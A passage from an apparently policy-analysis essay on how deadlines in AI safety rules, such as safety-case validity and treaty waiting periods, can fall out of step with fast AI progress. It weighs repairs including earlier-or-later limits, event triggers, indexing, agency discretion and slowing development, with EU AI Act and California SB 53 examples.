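The problem is worse when a rule slows the clock without slowing the danger. Suppose a company has reached 3.9 times its starting effective compute and doesn't want to write a new safety case. It can stop enlarging its training runs and spend the money on having its models think for longer when they are used, which the treaty's definition leaves out. Goemans and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally better Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The safety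 case would remain valid while the company's systems became more capable.

Standards that refer to other companies can move in the same way. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. If each company may accept as much risk as its rivals do, then when one relaxes its safeguards, the others may relax theirs too.

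### Ending at the earlier or later date

The simplest repair is to add a second limit to the safety case, which could expire when effective compute has risen fourfold or after 180 days, whichever comes first. A company that stopped the compute clock would then still need a new case within six months.

The treaty's wait, by contrast, should last for 90 days or until a valid safety case is in force, whichever comes *later*. In general, a permission should end at the earlier of two limits and a restraint at the later one. If a drafter reverses these, the company can use whichever clock favours it.

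More limits also mean more false alarms. Suppose a safety case lapses when any of four indicators passes its limit, and each has a 10% chance of doing so by mistake in a given year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9^4 = 34%.

Each false alarm could force the company to redo work that involves hundreds of people. If false alarms are common, staff may also start to treat a lapsed safety case as a formality. One remedy is to let the less reliable indicators trigger a quick check and only the reliable ones end the case. For restraints, the drawback is that the later date may never arrive, for example when a safety case takes longer to write than it stays valid.

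### Waiting for an event

Tying a step to an event can keep the steps in order at any pace. If the company files its safety case when the wait ends, the case can't lapse before then. The treaty's review could also start as soon as any safety case lapses before its model's wait is over. At four times the expected pace, the review would then start on day 55 instead of in year 23.

The readiness condition that the EU considered for its high-risk AI rules was an event trigger. The law firm CMS explains that the rules would have applied six months after the European Commission confirmed readiness, or 12 months after for AI built into regulated products. The Commission argued in its explanatory notes that this flexibility needed a time limit, so the proposal also set latest dates. For systems like the one that screens job applicants, the latest date would have applied unless the Commission confirmed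 readiness before June 2, 2027.

The trade site PPC Land wrote that the condition left businesses "in limbo" because nobody could say when the Commission would decide. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland said fixed, predictable dates were essential for legal certainty. Two European Parliament committees voted 101 to 9 for a position with fixed dates, according to the Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

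Delay is another risk. Companies often help write technical standards, and they would have less reason to finish them if the rules couldn't start until the standards were ready. The latest date for the rules to start limits how much companies could gain by delaying.

Denmark suggested a good compromise. It supported fixed dates for companies but wanted the official guidance to appear at least six months before the rules applied. Publishing the guidance would then be a deadline for the government. The final law does this only in part. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives August 1, 2027, as the date for guidelines on AI in regulated products, a year before those rules apply. It asks only that the Commission have most other support ready "in due time".

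### Indexing a period to progress

Governments already adjust some amounts automatically. The United States, for example, raises Social Security pensions each year in line with a consumer price index. A regulator could adjust the length of a safety case in a similar way:

new length = original length ÷ measured speed-up

A 180-day case would last 90 days if progress doubled. If the agency set the figure once a year, companies would know each deadline when they filed.

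AI progress is hard to measure, so every adjustment to a deadline would invite a lawsuit. Half a percentage point of error in the price index changes a $2,000 pension by $10. But under the range of estimates Lorica reports for Anthropic's speed-up, a 180-day case could last anywhere from 62 to 164 days. Statisticians can also collect prices from thousands of shops, while much of the evidence about AI progress belongs to the companies whose deadlines would depend on it.

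Annual adjustment also lags. If the pace doubles every year, a period based on last year's figure is twice as long as it should be. An agency could adjust more often, but then companies would have less notice and each estimate would be based on fewer models.

A regulator could limit the damage by capping each change at, say, 25%. A single bad estimate could then shorten a 180-day case to no less than 135 days. But after a real doubling, it would take three adjustments to reach 90 days. The formula should not apply to the waiting period, because it would shorten the wait just as research sped up.

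### Giving an agency the power to adjust

An agency can weigh evidence that doesn't fit a formula. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions in SB 53 each year from 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims are sensible, but they favour a compute threshold over measured capability, even where capability is a better indicator of the danger.

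Discretion makes deadlines less predictable, as the EU's postponement showed. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and the final law came out on July 24, 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. In February, Finland had asked that companies be given enough notice well before August. A company that spent the spring preparing for the old date did some of that work more than a year early, and one that waited in the hope of a postponement was lucky. Agencies can usually act faster than legislatures, but a 55-day safety case would have lapsed four times in the eight months the postponement took to become law.

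An agency's own procedures may run on the wrong clock too. When the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, the provider has to wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider. In that time, the leading models' effective compute grows about threefold at the treaty's expected pace, but a hundredfold at four times that pace. At the faster pace, the provider of a model that has fallen far behind may still carry duties meant for the most advanced ones. This at least errs on the side of caution, since a model doesn't become harmless when better ones appear.

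Narrow powers would reduce the uncertainty. The treaty could let an agency shorten a safety case's validity by up to half, provided it gave 30 days' notice and published its reasons. Companies could then plan for the worst case, but an industry that wanted to lobby against it could also prepare.

### Slowing development to fit the rules

The countries could also slow AI progress instead of changing the treaty's wording. If progress has reached four times the expected pace, cutting that pace by 39% makes the safety case last the full 90 days, and cutting it by 75% restores the original 220 days.

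This is the only one of these repairs that gives people more calendar time before AI reaches a given level. The others change when paperwork is due or when a company must stop. This repair also has the biggest drawbacks. Patients wait longer for treatments that AI might help to find, and a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. The countries would still need a trustworthy measure of the pace to know whether the cut had worked. If they enforced it through training compute alone, companies could shift their spending to scaffolds and longer thinking.

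The economic clock would be too slow even if growth in effective compute slowed severely. That growth would have to fall to about 6% a year for a fourfold rise to take 23 years. Holding the review every two years is much easier than slowing growth that much.

### When mixing clocks is sound

A policy can still use more than one clock. If training runs grow faster, more developers have to comply with SB 53, but the people who investigate an incident still have 15 days. The two clocks don't conflict, because neither period has to end before the other.

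Different dangers can also need different clocks. The same law can include a limit on an agent's unreviewed actions and a yearly review of a company's safety framework without converting one to the other. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. A safety case might consider an attacker with $1 million and three months. The three months can stay fixed, but $1 million buys more each year as prices fall, so the company should state the price it assumed and update it.

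Converting between clocks matters when one step depends on another, as with the treaty's wait and safety case. The drafters could keep both clocks and link them by having the company base its safety case on evidence from day 60, finish it by day 90, and renew it after a fourfold rise or 180 days, whichever came first.

| Pace of progress | Use may begin | Safety case lapses | Days of use before renewal |
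|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | Day 90 | Day 240 | 150 |
| Double | Day 90 | Day 170 | 80 |
| Four times | Day 90 | Day 115 | 25 |

The steps now stay in order at all three paces. At four times the pace, the company would probably have to stop using the model from day 115 until it finished the next safety case. That is a serious drawback, but the drafters would have chosen it knowingly, and the company could foresee it.

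The treaty should also state that it assumes tenfold growth and require a review if growth reaches 1.5 times that pace. At that point a safety case would still allow about 116 days of use, so the countries would have time to change the rules before the rules failed. If the measurement was wrong, the countries would have held an unnecessary meeting.
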